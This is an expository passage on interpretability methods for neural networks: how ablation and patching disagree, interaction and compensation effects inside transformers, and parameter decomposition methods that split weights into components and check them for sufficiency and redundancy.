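Ablation corresponds to occlusion with a baseline of 0, and patching to occlusion with a baseline taken from another input. The choice of baseline can determine whether a component looks essential or dispensable. In one of Khemais's constructions, two components each contribute 1 on input A and −0.5 on input B, so the scores are 2 and −1. Patching either component from A into B raises B's score to 0.5 and changes the answer. Ablating either one on B raises the score only to −0.5, and the answer stays the same.

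Patching and weight ablation also disagreed in a trained transformer. Patching one component changed the answer in 85% of cases, but with the weights behind that component ablated, the network still answered 57% of the inputs correctly.

The effects of real components also don't simply add up. In a transformer block, an attention head combines information from different positions and adds the result to a shared stream of numbers, which the block's multilayer perceptron (MLP) then reads. Ablating the head therefore changes what the MLP computes, even though the MLP's weights stay the same. Khemais derives a formula for this interaction and tests how much it matters in small transformers trained to look up values by their keys. Depending on a marker, the network receives either the key itself or a coded version that it must first decode.

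In one of these networks, ablating a single head made the network wrongly decode plain keys on 93% of inputs, while it still handled coded keys correctly. When Khemais also ablated the same block's MLP, the network handled plain keys correctly but treated coded keys as plain on 97.7% of inputs. Someone who saw only the first result would draw the opposite conclusion about what had been removed from someone who saw only the second.

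Across 39 such ablations, the simplified model predicted the damaged network's answers less well when the interaction was larger (rank correlation −0.83). A sharp threshold seemed to separate good predictions from bad ones in the first 14 ablations, but it failed when Khemais tested it on all 39.

Ablation can also trigger compensation. In the "Hydra effect", which Khemais cites, later layers of a language model partly make up for the loss of an ablated attention layer. The measured effect of the ablation then includes this compensation. Together with the inactive units that pruning activates, this is good evidence that changing the inside of a network can trigger computations that the original input did not. It doesn't show how far the hidden states are from those that occur on ordinary inputs.

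### Splitting the weights into components

If single weights in a dense network have no clear role, groups of weights still might. Parameter decomposition looks for such groups by writing the network's weights W as a sum of components:

W = P₁ + P₂ + … + P_C.

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) lists three requirements for splitting a network's weights into components. The components must add up to the original weights, the network should need as few of them as possible on any one input, and each should be simple, meaning it involves few weight matrices and few directions within them. For example, the linear model 2·x₁ + 3·x₂ has the weights (2, 3), which split into (2, 0) and (0, 3). On the input (1, 0), the component (2, 0) alone produces the full output of 2. Each component in this model belongs to one input feature, but in a deep network a component can lie in any layer and respond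 to a combination of many features.

An earlier method, attribution-based parameter decomposition, learned the components by running the network twice on each input. After the first run, it used gradients to estimate each component's importance to the output. It then ran the network again with only the sum of the k most important components as its weights. Training adjusted the components to make the second output match the first.

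That procedure resembles the pruning objective, and matching a single output allows the same mistake. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) more strictly requires every subset of components that contains the important ones to be sufficient for the output. In the four-unit network above, the pair a and c fails this condition, because restoring b but not d makes c inactive again and lowers the output from 1 to 0. The pair b and d passes, because the output stays at 1 whether a, c or both are restored. The condition therefore excludes a path that works only while other parts of the network are missing.

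If two mechanisms can each produce the output, a method that seeks the smallest sufficient set may keep only one. Small occlusion patches miss redundant evidence in a similar way. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) tests for such omissions by ablating a component twice, once with only the selected components running and once in the full model. If the damage is large in the first case but slight in the second, something outside the selected set must be able to do the same job. In a toy model built to contain redundant mechanisms, the decomposition missed many of them. A decomposition aimed at code for the Python libraries numpy and pandas appeared complete, but preliminary evidence suggested that one aimed at CSS, the language that styles web pages, was missing mechanisms.
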